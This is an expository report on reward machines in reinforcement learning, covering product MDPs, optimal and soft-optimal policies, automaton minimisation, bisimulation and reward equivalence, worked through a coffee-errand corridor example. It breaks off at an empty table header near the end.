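# When two reward machines are the same: equal languages, equal rewards and equal optimal policies

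## Reward machines and the environments they run in

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. A reward machine specifies those rewards when the task has stages. It is a finite automaton, a diagram of nodes joined by arrows, which reads a stream of high-level events ("the agent has reached the coffee machine") and outputs a numerical reward for each one. In the standard example, the agent must fetch a coffee and then take it to an office. Reaching the office should earn a reward only if the agent got the coffee first. The machine's current node records whether it did, which can't be determined from the agent's position on the floor plan.

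Reward machines and the coffee errand come from *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018). They started from the fact that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, but programmers then hide it from the learner as a black box. An agent that can inspect the machine can see that the errand has two stages and learn each of them separately. A longer paper, *Reward Machines* by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020, published in a journal in 2022), cleaned up the definition and added more learning methods.

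Rewards that depend on history were studied before reward machines. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, trace the subject to 1996, when Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove expanded each state of the environment to include just enough information about the past. If only the first achievement of a goal counts, one extra bit recording whether the goal has already been true is enough. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (2017) got the extra information from automata running alongside the environment, which is very nearly the construction below. More recent work concentrates on obtaining the machine without writing it by hand. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) learns them when the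 event detector makes mistakes.

### The environment and its labels

The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple (S, A, P, μ, γ). S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The tuple omits the usual reward function because the reward machine supplies the rewards.

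One small environment is a corridor of three cells, with a coffee machine at the left end, a hall in the middle and an office at the right end. The agent starts in the hall and can step left or right. If it steps into an end wall, it stays where it is.

A labelling function L translates states into events. In the papers of Toro Icarte and co-authors a label is a set of propositions, all those that hold at the moment. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, use the simpler convention of one label per state, and nothing is lost by it, since a whole set of propositions can count as a single label. The corridor needs three labels: c at the coffee machine, o at the office, n (nothing) in the hall. After each action the machine reads the label of the cell where the agent now stands. (Shehab and co-authors also feed it the label of the starting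 state, which moves everything along by one step.)

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In its most general form it maps the entire history so far to a probability for each action; a narrower kind looks only at the current state. If the agent receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, its discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and its aim is to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible. All examples use γ = 0.9.

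### Task automata and reward machines

The plainer of the two kinds of automaton only answers yes or no. A task automaton, or deterministic finite automaton (DFA), is a tuple (Q, q0, Σ, δ, F). Q is a finite set of nodes, q0 the initial node, Σ the set of labels, and F the set of accepting nodes. The transition function δ : Q × Σ → Q gives the next node for each node and label. Applying it label after label yields the extended function δ*, so that δ*(q0, w) is the node the automaton reaches from q0 after the whole sequence w. The automaton accepts w if that node lies in F, and its language is the set of all finite sequences it accepts. (The word "state" stays with the environment; automata have nodes.)

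A reward machine has the same nodes and arrows but outputs numerical rewards instead of a verdict. It is a tuple (U, u0, Σ, δᵤ, δᵣ), in which U, u0, Σ and δᵤ : U × Σ → U play the same roles as before, and δᵣ : U × Σ → ℝ gives the reward for reading a label at a node. Automata theorists would call this a Mealy machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues call it a *simple* reward machine, because their general version outputs a reward function of the state, the action and the next state instead of a number.

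Definitions also differ in what determines the reward, which affects how many nodes a task seems to need. In some, including *RM-VLM*, the reward depends on the pair of nodes an arrow connects and not on the label. Suppose the agent should receive 1 every time it is at the office and 0 otherwise. If rewards depend on (node, label), one node is enough, with a loop that gives 1 on the label o and 0 on every other label. If rewards depend on the pair of nodes, that loop can carry only one number, so the machine needs two nodes, one for "the last label was o" and one for "it was not". Node counts are therefore comparable only within one definition. From here on, this report uses rewards that depend on (node, label).

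A reward machine has finitely many nodes, and its rewards can depend on the past only through the node it has reached. It can distinguish "coffee, then office" from "office, then coffee", or reward an agent for repeatedly patrolling four rooms in a fixed order. It cannot base rewards on how many times an event has occurred if that number is unbounded.

### The coffee machine M and the office machine N

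This report uses two reward machines as recurring examples. The coffee machine M gives a reward of 1 for the first visit to the office with coffee in hand, while the office machine N gives a reward of 1 for the first visit to the office, with or without coffee. N is Thiébaux and colleagues' example of a "first achievement of a goal" task, and its two nodes correspond to the one extra bit in their version.

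| Machine | Node | On c | On o | On n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | u0 (no coffee) | to u1, pays 0 | stays, pays 0 | stays, pays 0 |
| M | u1 (coffee held) | stays, pays 0 | to u2, pays 1 | stays, pays 0 |
| M | u2 (done) | stays, pays 0 | stays, pays 0 | stays, pays 0 |
| N | v0 (office not yet visited) | stays, pays 0 | to v1, pays 1 | stays, pays 0 |
| N | v1 (done) | stays, pays 0 | stays, pays 0 | stays, pays 0 |

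Neither machine has accepting nodes, but we can make some of their nodes accepting. If we make u2 accepting and remove the rewards, M becomes a task automaton for the sequences in which a c comes somewhere before an o. If we make v1 accepting, N accepts every sequence that contains an o.

Suppose the agent steps from the hall into the office, goes back through the hall to the coffee machine, and returns through the hall to the office, so that the labels are o, n, c, n, o. M stays in u0 for the first two labels, moves to u1 on c, stays there on n, and gives a reward of 1 on the final o. That reward comes at step 4, counting from 0, so the return is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. N gives a reward of 1 on the first label and 0 afterwards, so the return is 1. If the agent had gone for the coffee first, producing c, n, o, both machines would have given a reward of 1 at step 2, for a return of 0.81 each.

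### Running the two together

Under M, an agent in the hall should go left if it has no coffee and right if it does. A policy that depends only on the agent's cell cannot do this. If it always chooses the same direction in the hall, the agent never completes the errand and the return is 0. The best such policy chooses left or right with equal probability each time the agent is in the hall, and its expected return is about 0.57. An agent that always takes the correct direction gets a return of 0.81.

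The remedy is to let the agent see the node as well. Formally, one builds the product of environment and machine, which is itself an MDP. Its states are pairs (s, u), its actions and discount factor are those of the environment, and it starts with the machine at its initial node. Its transitions and rewards are

P′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

r′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = δᵣ(u, L(s′)).

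The environment's transitions are unchanged, the reward machine updates its state based on the label of the new environment state, and the reward is what the machine outputs on that label. In the corridor, the product with M has nine pairs of environment and machine states, of which the agent can reach seven. For instance, the agent can't be at the coffee machine while M is in u0, because arriving there moves M to u1.

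The rewards looked history-dependent when only the cell was visible. In the product they depend only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so the product is an ordinary MDP and the usual theory applies. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected return in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached.

An agent that tracks only the pair (s, u) can do as well as one that remembers its whole history. This follows from a general fact proved in Jamieson's lecture notes for a University of Washington course. In any MDP of this kind, a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state can attain the best return over all policies, including randomised ones with unlimited memory. The proof separates the first reward from the rest. Let V*(s′) be the highest return any policy could achieve starting from s′. The future of an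 MDP depends on the past only through the present state, so once the agent reaches s′, all later rewards together contribute at most γV*(s′), however it got there. An agent therefore achieves the best return by picking, at each state, the action with the highest expected value of (reward now + γV* of the next state). In the product, the current state is the pair (s, u), since the past beyond s affects future rewards only through the machine's node u.

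In lectures at MIT, Wu (2023) shows that for any history-based policy, there is a matching policy that uses only the current state and the time. At each time, both policies have the same probability of being in each state and taking each action there. Expected reward depends only on these probabilities, so the two policies have the same expected return.

### Optimal and soft-optimal policies

A policy on the product is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted return. In the corridor, an optimal policy under M moves left from the hall when the agent has no coffee, then right twice. An optimal policy under N moves right immediately, for a return of 1.

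There is always at least one optimal policy, but there may be many. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, describe the full set. An action is optimal in a state if taking it and then acting optimally gives the highest expected return possible from that state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it puts all its probability on optimal actions. If two actions are optimal in the same state, every mixture of them is optimal too. This happens in the corridor once M has reached u2, because no further reward is possible and every action is therefore optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention the extreme case of a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal.

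This is awkward for anyone who wants to ask whether two machines have "the same optimal policy", and much of the literature gets round it by changing the objective slightly. At each step the agent receives, on top of the reward, a bonus λH, where λ > 0 is a fixed weight and H is the entropy of its action probabilities at that moment:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

The entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely, so the bonus pays the agent for keeping its options open. The policy that maximises the discounted sum of rewards and bonuses is the soft-optimal policy. Cao and colleagues derive its form, which for the product is

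π(a | s, u) = exp(Q(s, u, a)/λ) / [sum of exp(Q(s, u, a′)/λ) over all actions a′].

Here Q(s, u, a) is the value, including bonuses, of taking action a at the pair (s, u) and acting soft-optimally afterwards. The soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability and gives better actions a higher one.

The soft-optimal policy is unique. At a given pair, the value of what comes later is an average of the Q's, which is linear in the action probabilities. A linear function can be flat along an edge, so actions can tie. Adding the entropy term, which is strictly concave, leaves only one maximum. The Q's are also unique because γ < 1. Müller and Cayci prove uniqueness for the problem as a whole by rewriting it as a choice of how often each state and action should occur.

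In the corridor with M and λ = 0.1, the soft-optimal agent in the hall goes left with probability about 0.90 when it has no coffee and right with probability about 0.94 when it has coffee. After delivery, when any action is optimal, it goes left or right with probability exactly one half each. The soft-optimal policy is not quite optimal by the original standard, because it sometimes heads for the office without coffee. As λ shrinks to zero, this loss disappears and the soft-optimal policy tends to the optimal policy that is most random over the states it visits.

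### When two machines look different

Somebody else may write the coffee errand with a fourth node that records whether the agent passed the office before it had the coffee. This node doesn't change any rewards, but the resulting diagram differs from M. Rewards can differ as well, for example if a designer adds a small reward for picking up the coffee to speed up learning. An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour has to infer a machine from it. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) call this problem ill-posed in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, because several machines can make the same policy optimal.

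M and another machine can look different and still be the same in any of three senses. They have the same language if, with accepting nodes chosen for each, they accept exactly the same finite label sequences. They have the same rewards if both give the same reward at each step of any label sequence. They have the same optimal policies if an agent acting optimally would act the same way under both after any history the environment allows.

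## Accepting the same label sequences: language equivalence and the Myhill–Nerode theorem

Of the three ways two machines can be the same, equality of languages has the most complete theory. Mathematicians worked out most of it in the 1950s.

Two task automata over the same labels are language-equivalent if they accept exactly the same finite label sequences. In symbols, if the automata have initial nodes p0 and q0, transition functions δ₁ and δ₂, and accepting sets F₁ and F₂, then for every finite sequence w

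δ₁*(p0, w) ∈ F₁ exactly when δ₂*(q0, w) ∈ F₂.

Language equivalence covers every label sequence, including those that no agent can produce. In the corridor, the hall lies between the coffee machine and the office, so o never comes directly after c. Two automata still have different languages if only one of them accepts the sequence c, o.

Three automata will serve as examples, each with its number of nodes as a subscript. M₃ (a c somewhere before an o) and N₂ (an o anywhere) are the task automata made from M and N by accepting at u2 and v1. M₄ is a clumsier M₃, in which two nodes, u1a and u1b, do the work of u1:

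| Node of M₄ | On c | On o | On n | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | u1a | u0 | u0 | no |
| u1a | u1a | u2 | u1b | no |
| u1b | u1b | u2 | u1a | no |
| u2 | u2 | u2 | u2 | yes |

While the agent is carrying coffee, M₄'s node also records whether the number of n's since the pickup is even or odd. The errand doesn't depend on that number, so M₃ and M₄ ought to have the same language. We can't confirm this by trying every label sequence, because there are infinitely many.

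### Histories that no continuation separates

The solution is to compare histories by what can still happen after them. Here xz means the sequence x followed by the sequence z, and ε is the empty sequence. For a fixed language L, a continuation z *separates* the histories x and y if exactly one of xz and yz belongs to L. If no continuation separates them, x and y are equivalent, written x ~ y. MacIver's *The Myhill–Nerode theorem and the Minimal Deterministic Automaton* calls the continuations tests, so equivalent histories pass exactly the same tests.

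The language of M₃ has three classes of equivalent histories: those with no c, those with a c but no o after it, and those with a c and a later o. The continuation o separates the first class (no coffee yet) from the second (coffee in hand), because it completes the errand only if the agent has the coffee. The empty continuation separates the third class, where the errand is finished, from the other two. No continuation separates two histories in the same class. For example, after the history o, n and after the empty history ε, the agent still needs a c and then an o.

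By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, some finite automaton accepts L if and only if ~ has finitely many classes. The smallest automaton for L then has one node for each class and is unique up to isomorphism.

The name Myhill–Nerode covers two slightly different results, which Rabin and Scott (1959) present in succession in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*. Myhill's relation compares x and y with arbitrary sequences placed before and after them, while Nerode's only adds sequences after them. Nerode (1958), in *Linear automaton transformations*, worked with a more involved kind of automaton, and Rabin and Scott simplified the theorem. In the coffee errand, the histories ε and o are equivalent under Nerode's relation because neither contains a c. They are not equivalent under Myhill's, because putting a c in front of each gives c and "c, o", and only "c, o" is in the language. Myhill's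 relation has five classes here, with representatives ε, c, o, "o, c" and "c, o". Nerode's has three, one for each node of the minimal machine.

### Why the theorem holds

Appending the same label to two equivalent histories leaves them equivalent. Suppose x ~ y, and let a be any label. If some continuation z separated xa from ya, then az would separate x from y, contradicting x ~ y.

The classes can therefore serve as the nodes of an automaton. The initial node is [ε], where [x] denotes the class of x. The label a leads from [x] to [xa], and [x] is accepting if x is in L. The arrows don't depend on which member of the class we pick, as we just proved. Acceptance doesn't either, because the empty continuation separates any history in L from any history outside it. After reading w, the automaton is at [w], so it accepts w exactly when w is in L. If there are finitely many classes, this is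 a finite automaton for L.

Take any other automaton D for L and delete the nodes that no sequence reaches. If x and y lead D to the same node, then for every z, xz and yz also lead to a common node, so D accepts both or neither. Hence x ~ y. All the sequences that lead to a given node are therefore in one class, although sequences in the same class may lead to different nodes. D has at least as many nodes as there are classes, so a language with a finite automaton has finitely many classes.

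The smallest automaton is unique up to the names of its nodes. If D has exactly as many nodes as there are classes, then D is the automaton of classes with its nodes renamed, because each class has exactly one node in D. The initial node is the one for [ε], an arrow labelled a from the node for [x] ends at the node for [xa], and the accepting nodes are those whose histories lie in L.

The theorem also shows which tasks no finite automaton can recognize. Rabin and Scott's example, written with the coffee labels, is the language of sequences with some number of c's, then one o, then the same number of c's. Three c's and five c's are not equivalent, because adding "o, c, c, c" gives a sequence in the language only after three c's. The same argument works for any two different numbers, so there are infinitely many classes and no finite automaton accepts the language.

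### Partition refinement

The automaton of classes is built from infinite sets of histories, which a computer cannot list in full, so a program that starts from a given automaton compares its nodes instead. Berstel, Boasson and colleagues (2010), in *Minimization of automata*, define a node's *future* as the set of sequences that lead from it to acceptance. Two nodes with the same future are duplicates, and minimising an automaton means deleting the unreachable nodes and merging the duplicates.

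Moore's algorithm, from 1956, finds the duplicates by elimination. It begins by putting the accepting nodes in one block and all the others in another. In each round it compares nodes within a block, and it splits two of them apart if some label takes them to different blocks. It stops after a round with no splits. On M₄ it runs as follows:

| Round | Blocks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {u0, u1a, u1b}, {u2} | only u2 accepts |
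| 1 | {u0}, {u1a, u1b}, {u2} | o takes u1a and u1b to u2, but leaves u0 where it is |
| 2 | {u0}, {u1a, u1b}, {u2} | no label takes u1a and u1b to different blocks |

In round 2, the label c leaves both nodes in place, o takes both to u2, and n swaps them, which keeps both inside their block. The four nodes therefore form three blocks. Drawing one node per block and keeping the arrows gives M₃.

Moore's algorithm starts with u1a and u1b in the same group and keeps them together because it finds no difference between them. A method that starts with all nodes separate, and merges two only when their arrows already lead to the same places, would make no merges on M₄. The n arrows of u1a and u1b lead to each other, so one would have to know that the two nodes are duplicates before merging them. Merging from the bottom up does work for automata without cycles, such as those that store dictionaries,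 and Berstel and colleagues describe a version that takes linear time.

After h rounds, two nodes share a block exactly when no continuation of h labels or fewer separates them. This gives a useful bound. The algorithm starts with at most two blocks, every round except the last adds at least one, and an automaton with n nodes can't have more than n blocks. So at most n − 2 rounds make a split, and any two nodes with different futures have a separating continuation of at most n − 2 labels. (*Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) has a short proof.)

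Some automata do need that many rounds. One example is a ring of eight nodes, numbered 0 to 7, in which a single label moves one place forward and nodes 1, 4 and 6 accept. The verdicts from node 0 and node 5 agree for continuations of length 0 to 5. They differ at length 6, because node 0 leads to node 6, which accepts, and node 5 leads to node 3, which doesn't. This ring belongs to a family called Fibonacci automata, which *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (Heemstra, Martens and Wijs, 2025) used as hard test cases.

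With k labels, each of Moore's rounds takes time proportional to kn, so the worst case is of order kn². Hopcroft's 1971 algorithm reduces this to order kn log n, and it was still the fastest known for the general case when Berstel and colleagues wrote their survey. It keeps a list of blocks whose incoming arrows it has yet to check. When a block splits, it can usually add just the smaller half to the list, because the nodes that lead into the larger half can be worked out from those that lead into the old block and those that lead into the smaller half. It therefore rechecks an arrow only after the block the arrow points into has shrunk to half its size or less, which can happen at most log₂ n times. The difference in speed matters for automata with millions of nodes, but either algorithm is instantaneous for hand-written task automata with a handful of nodes.

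### Running two automata side by side

One way to compare two automata is to minimise both and check whether the results are isomorphic. A more direct test runs both automata on the same labels and lists the pairs of nodes they reach, starting with the pair of initial nodes. If exactly one node of a pair accepts, the languages differ. Otherwise, the test follows each label from that pair in both automata and adds the resulting pair to the list unless it is already there. If the test examines every pair on the list without finding a difference, the languages are equal.

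For M₃ and M₄ the list is short:

| Pair (M₃, M₄) | Verdicts | On c | On o | On n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (u0, u0) | both reject | (u1, u1a) | (u0, u0) | (u0, u0) |
| (u1, u1a) | both reject | (u1, u1a) | (u2, u2) | (u1, u1b) |
| (u1, u1b) | both reject | (u1, u1b) | (u2, u2) | (u1, u1a) |
| (u2, u2) | both accept | (u2, u2) | (u2, u2) | (u2, u2) |

The test reaches four of the twelve possible pairs. In each, both machines accept or both reject, so M₃ and M₄ are language-equivalent. For M₃ and N₂, the initial pair (u0, v0) passes, but the label o leads to (u0, v1), where only N₂ accepts, and the test stops. The labels that lead to a mismatch form a counterexample, here the one-label sequence o.

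Almeida, Moreira and Reis (2009) prove the test correct in *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages*. The final list contains exactly the pairs that some label sequence reaches, so it includes a mismatch if and only if one automaton accepts a sequence that the other rejects. Automata with m and n nodes have at most mn pairs, so the test always finishes.

Hopcroft and Karp's algorithm skips most of the pairs. If p has already been matched with q and q with r, checking p against r is redundant, so the algorithm merges matched nodes into groups and skips any pair already in the same group. Each merge reduces the number of groups by one, so there can be at most m + n − 1 merges. For a ring of two nodes and a ring of three, with one label and every node accepting, the plain test checks all six pairs, while the version with groups stops after four merges. The running time of Hopcroft and Karp's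 algorithm is almost proportional to k(m + n).

The same reasoning limits the length of the shortest sequence that separates two automata. Rabin and Scott proved that, if the languages differ, some sequence of fewer than mn labels separates them, because a shortest route to a mismatched pair never visits a pair twice. The best possible bound is much lower, at m + n − 2. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011) give this bound in *Remarks on Separating Words* and note that it follows from minimisation. Both automata can be drawn as one diagram with m + n nodes, and the bound of "number of nodes minus 2" then applies to the two initial nodes.

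For M₃ and M₄, agreement on all 364 sequences of up to 5 labels would therefore prove the languages equal. Rabin and Scott's bound would require checking all 265,720 sequences of up to 11 labels. The two rings show that m + n − 2 can't be lowered. If the ring of two accepts the odd lengths and the ring of three accepts lengths 1, 4, 7 and so on, they agree on lengths 0, 1 and 2 and first disagree at length 3, which is 2 + 3 − 2.

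### Bisimulation

A list of pairs that passes the side-by-side test is an example of a *bisimulation*. *Automata and Coinduction (an exercise in coalgebra)* (Rutten, 1998) defines a bisimulation between two deterministic automata as a relation R between their nodes that meets two conditions whenever it relates p and q. First, either both p and q accept or neither does. Second, for every label a, R also relates the node reached from p by a to the node reached from q by a. Two nodes are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them.

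The definition covers only single steps, whereas language equivalence concerns whole sequences. The two conditions are equivalent for deterministic automata with an arrow for every label at every node.

Suppose first that R is a bisimulation and relates p and q. Then p and q either both accept the empty sequence or both reject it. Reading the first label of a longer sequence takes the two automata from p and q to nodes that R also relates. The rest of the sequence is one label shorter, so by induction on length, p and q accept the same sequences.

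For the converse, let R relate p and q whenever they have the same future. Then R is a bisimulation. If p and q have the same future, ε is in both futures or in neither, so both nodes accept or neither does. After the label a, each new node's future consists of all z for which az was in the old node's future, so the new futures are also equal.

To show that two automata have the same language, it is enough to find one bisimulation that relates their initial nodes. Almeida and colleagues point out that Hopcroft and Karp's algorithm computes the finest such relation that identifies the initial nodes, while minimisation needs the coarsest. People who verify software use the same idea. Kappé, Silva and Wagemaker (2025) open *Kleene Algebra* with a convoluted loop and a simpler version of it, and develop the theory for proving that both programs behave identically.

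The second half of the proof fails if arrows may be missing. Suppose one automaton consists of a single accepting node with no arrows, and another has an accepting node whose arrows all lead to a rejecting dead end. Both accept only the empty sequence, but they aren't bisimilar, since only the second can take a step. *Structural characterization of Cayley graphs* (2016) proves that equal languages still give bisimilar nodes in deterministic automata with missing arrows, provided that every node can reach an accepting node. Alternatively, every missing arrow can be sent to a rejecting node that loops on all labels. The definition of a task automaton used here already requires every node to have an arrow for every label.

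### Where nondeterminism changes the picture

In a nondeterministic automaton, a node may have several outgoing arrows with the same label, or none with a given label. The automaton accepts a sequence if at least one possible route ends at an accepting node. Rabin and Scott introduced these automata and showed that they accept no more languages than deterministic ones, because a deterministic automaton can keep track of the set of nodes where the nondeterministic one might be.

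Bisimilar nodes still have the same language if bisimulation now means that each automaton can match every step of the other, but nodes with the same language need not be bisimilar. For example, one automaton might read c and reach a node from which either o or n leads to acceptance. On reading c, another might be able to move either to a node where only o leads to acceptance or to a node where only n does. Both automata accept exactly "c, o" and "c, n", but neither of the second automaton's two nodes matches the node that allows both o and n.

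Minimal nondeterministic automata are also not unique. Take the language of sequences that end in n, o, where the agent has just walked from the hall into the office. A deterministic automaton for this language needs three nodes, for "no progress", "just read n" and "just read n, o". A nondeterministic automaton can also use three. Its initial node loops on every label, and an accepting route leaves that node on the last n, moves to a second node, and from there reaches the accepting node on o. The second node has no arrow for c or n, so the two diagrams are not isomorphic. Two nodes are too few for any automaton, because an accepting route for n, o passes through three nodes, and if any two of them coincided, the automaton would also accept ε, n or o.

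Nondeterminism causes even greater problems in practice. A nondeterministic automaton needs only 11 nodes to accept the sequences whose tenth label from the end is c, but the smallest deterministic one needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Almeida and colleagues note that testing two nondeterministic automata for equality is PSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. According to Demaine and colleagues, the bound on the shortest separating sequence also becomes exponential. Reward machines avoid these problems because they are deterministic.

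### The differences that minimisation removes

For deterministic automata with all their arrows, the theorem limits how two language-equivalent diagrams can differ. There are only three kinds of difference:

- **Names.** Calling u1 "coffee held" or "node 7" changes nothing, and neither does the order in which a file lists the nodes.
- **Unreachable nodes.** A designer might leave behind a node for "coffee spilled" after deleting the label that led to it. No sequence arrives there, so its arrows and its verdict have no effect.
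- **Duplicate nodes.** M₄'s u1a and u1b are duplicates. So is the extra node in the version of the errand that records whether the agent passed the office before it had the coffee. With or without that detour, the agent still needs a c and then an o.

Deleting the unreachable nodes and merging the duplicates turns either diagram into the automaton of classes, up to names.

Which nodes count as duplicates depends on which nodes accept. If we make u1 in M₃ accepting, as u2 already is, the language becomes "every sequence that contains a c". Every continuation from u1 or u2 now leads to acceptance, so they can be merged, and the automaton needs only two nodes. But the merged automaton no longer marks when delivery happens, which is when M gives its reward. For a machine with rewards, the relation between histories therefore has to compare the rewards along each continuation instead of whether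 the sequence is accepted at the end.

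## Emitting the same rewards, and how this differs from accepting the same sequences

Two reward machines are *reward-equivalent* if they give the same reward at every step of every label sequence. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) also defines equivalence for single nodes. Nodes u and v are equivalent if starting at either one gives the same rewards for every label sequence. Neither definition depends on which nodes are accepting.

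Reward equivalence can still be stated in terms of languages. A finite machine has finitely many arrows, so it emits only finitely many different rewards. For each reward r, the label sequences whose last label yields r form a language. Two machines are reward-equivalent exactly when they have the same language for every r. None of these languages has to be the language of the task automaton, however. In M, the last label yields 1 when it is the first o after a c. The automaton M₃ accepts the sequences that end with this o and all their continuations, such as c, o, n, where the last label yields 0.

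### Histories that earn the same from now on

The Myhill–Nerode argument carries over to rewards once we decide what to compare. It won't do to compare the whole reward records of xz and yz, because x and y may have different lengths. Fica and Otop (2025), in *Active Automata Learning with Advice*, get round this by looking only at the last output. Write ρ(w) for the reward earned by the last label of w. Two histories x and y are then equivalent if

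ρ(xz) = ρ(yz) for every nonempty sequence z.

In other words, whatever labels come next, they earn the same after x as after y.

The continuation z must be nonempty. Fica and Otop allow z to be empty, which also compares the rewards just emitted for x and y. That gives the wrong count for machines whose rewards depend on (node, label). For example, in the one-node machine that emits 1 on every o and 0 on everything else, the empty continuation would separate the history n from the history o. Rewards already emitted can't affect what happens next, so the machine doesn't need to store them.

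A rule for assigning rewards to label sequences has a finite reward machine if and only if this relation has finitely many classes. The smallest machine has one node per class and is unique up to the names of its nodes. As before, the classes serve as nodes. When the machine reads the label a at node [x], it emits ρ(xa) and moves to [xa]. The reward and the next node don't depend on which member of the class we pick. If x and y are equivalent, taking z = a shows that xa and ya earn the same last reward, and taking z = az′ shows that xa and ya are equivalent too. The rest of the proof is the same as for languages.

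M has the same three classes as M₃, but different continuations separate them. For M₃, the empty continuation separates a finished errand from an unstarted one. M does not accept or reject sequences, and any single label earns 0 in both situations, so separating them takes two labels, c then o, which earn a reward only if the errand is unfinished.

### Testing and minimising

Xu and colleagues compare reward machines by turning each one into an automaton that reads (label, reward) pairs. The machine's original nodes all accept, and a pair with the wrong reward leads to a single new rejecting node that the automaton never leaves. The automaton therefore accepts a sequence of pairs exactly when the machine would output those rewards for those labels. Two reward machines are equivalent if and only if their automata have the same language, so any test for whether two automata have the same language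 can determine whether the machines are equivalent.

Adapting the tests directly is simpler. To compare two reward machines, we run them side by side and check at each pair of nodes that every label gives the same reward in both. To minimise one machine, we start Moore's algorithm by grouping nodes that give the same reward on every label, instead of grouping them by whether they accept.

The machine M′ adds a fourth node, w, to the errand machine M, for an agent that has passed the office without coffee. The label o leads from u0 to w, and c leads from w to u1. Everything else is as in M. The starting blocks are {u0, w, u2} and {u1}, because only u1 ever emits a nonzero reward. In the next round, c takes u0 and w to u1 but leaves u2 where it is, so u2 gets its own block. After that, no label separates u0 from w, and merging them gives M.

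If two machines with m and n nodes emit different rewards, they do so on some sequence of at most m + n − 1 labels. This is because the starting blocks already separate nodes whose rewards differ on a single label, and at most m + n − 2 further rounds can split a block. For M and M′, checking all sequences of six labels would be enough.

Redundant nodes turn up in practice. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning of non-Markovian Reward Models*, wrote a seven-node machine for one of their test problems. Using Angluin's L* algorithm, which queries the rewards for chosen sequences, an agent learned an equivalent machine with six nodes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes*, use the same kind of refinement on environments with a hidden component. They first separate hidden modes with different rewards,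 then keep splitting until nothing changes. On one test problem, this reduced 216 states to 25 without changing any reward, transition or optimal value.

### Equal rewards, equal optimal policies

If an equivalent reward machine replaces the original while the environment and policy stay fixed, the labels along any trajectory earn the same rewards as before. Even if the policy uses the entire history, including past rewards, the agent sees the same history and chooses actions with the same probabilities. Every trajectory therefore keeps its probability and its discounted return.

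So every policy has the same expected return under both machines in every environment. Reward-equivalent machines therefore have the same optimal policies. They also have the same soft-optimal policy, since the entropy bonus depends only on the action probabilities.

The argument works trajectory by trajectory, so it does not rely on discounting. It also applies to maximising the average reward per step, as Rens and colleagues do. The converse is false, because doubling every reward that M emits changes the rewards but not the optimal policies.

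Xu and colleagues prove a more local version. Let q(s, u, a) be the highest expected return an agent can get if it starts with action a in state s, with the machine at node u. They prove that if nodes u and v are equivalent, then q(s, u, a) = q(s, v, a) for every state s and action a.

The proof gives the agent only k steps to live and then lets k grow. With no steps left, every value is 0. With k steps left,

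qₖ(s, u, a) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [δᵣ(u, L(s′)) + γ · max over a′ of qₖ₋₁(s′, u′, a′)],

where u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)) is the next node. Suppose the theorem holds for k − 1 steps, and replace u with an equivalent node v. The immediate reward doesn't change, because a single label is one of the continuations on which u and v agree. The next nodes are again equivalent, so by assumption the values that follow are equal too. Hence the theorem holds for k steps. As k grows, qₖ converges to q because γ < 1, and two sequences that agree at every k have the same limit.

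We can check this in the corridor by comparing u0 and w in M′. For an agent in the hall without coffee, left is worth 0.81 and right is worth 0.6561 at both nodes. With a horizon of three or four steps, left is worth 0.81 and right is worth 0, again at both nodes.

The theorem assumes that both machines encode the rewards of the same environment, but its proof uses only the equivalence of the two nodes. The proof also works for soft-optimal values, which replace the maximum with λ log[sum of exp(q/λ)]. Xu and colleagues wanted the result for their learning algorithm, JIRP, which repeatedly revises its inferred reward machine and can carry learned values over from one version to the next.

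### One language, two ways to pay

A task automaton specifies which sequences count as success, but not when to reward them. Thiébaux and colleagues give separate formulas for rewarding the first time a condition holds, every time it holds, and every step from the first time on, and the choice among them can change which action is best.

Let the label g mean that the agent is in a goal area, and n that it is not. A sequence counts as a success if it ends in g. We can add two different reward rules to the following diagram, both of which give a reward of 0 on n.

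| Node | On g | On n | Accepting? | First-time rule pays on g | Every-time rule pays on g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p0 (never at the goal) | p1 | p0 | no | 1 | 1 |
| p1 (at the goal now) | p1 | p2 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| p2 (has left the goal) | p1 | p2 | no | 0 | 1 |

The two machines have the same nodes, arrows and accepting node, so they have the same language. An agent in this example has two actions. Action A takes it straight into the goal area, but it has to leave after one step and can't return. Action B takes it to a waiting room for one step and then into the goal area for good.

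| Action | Labels | First-time return | Every-time return |
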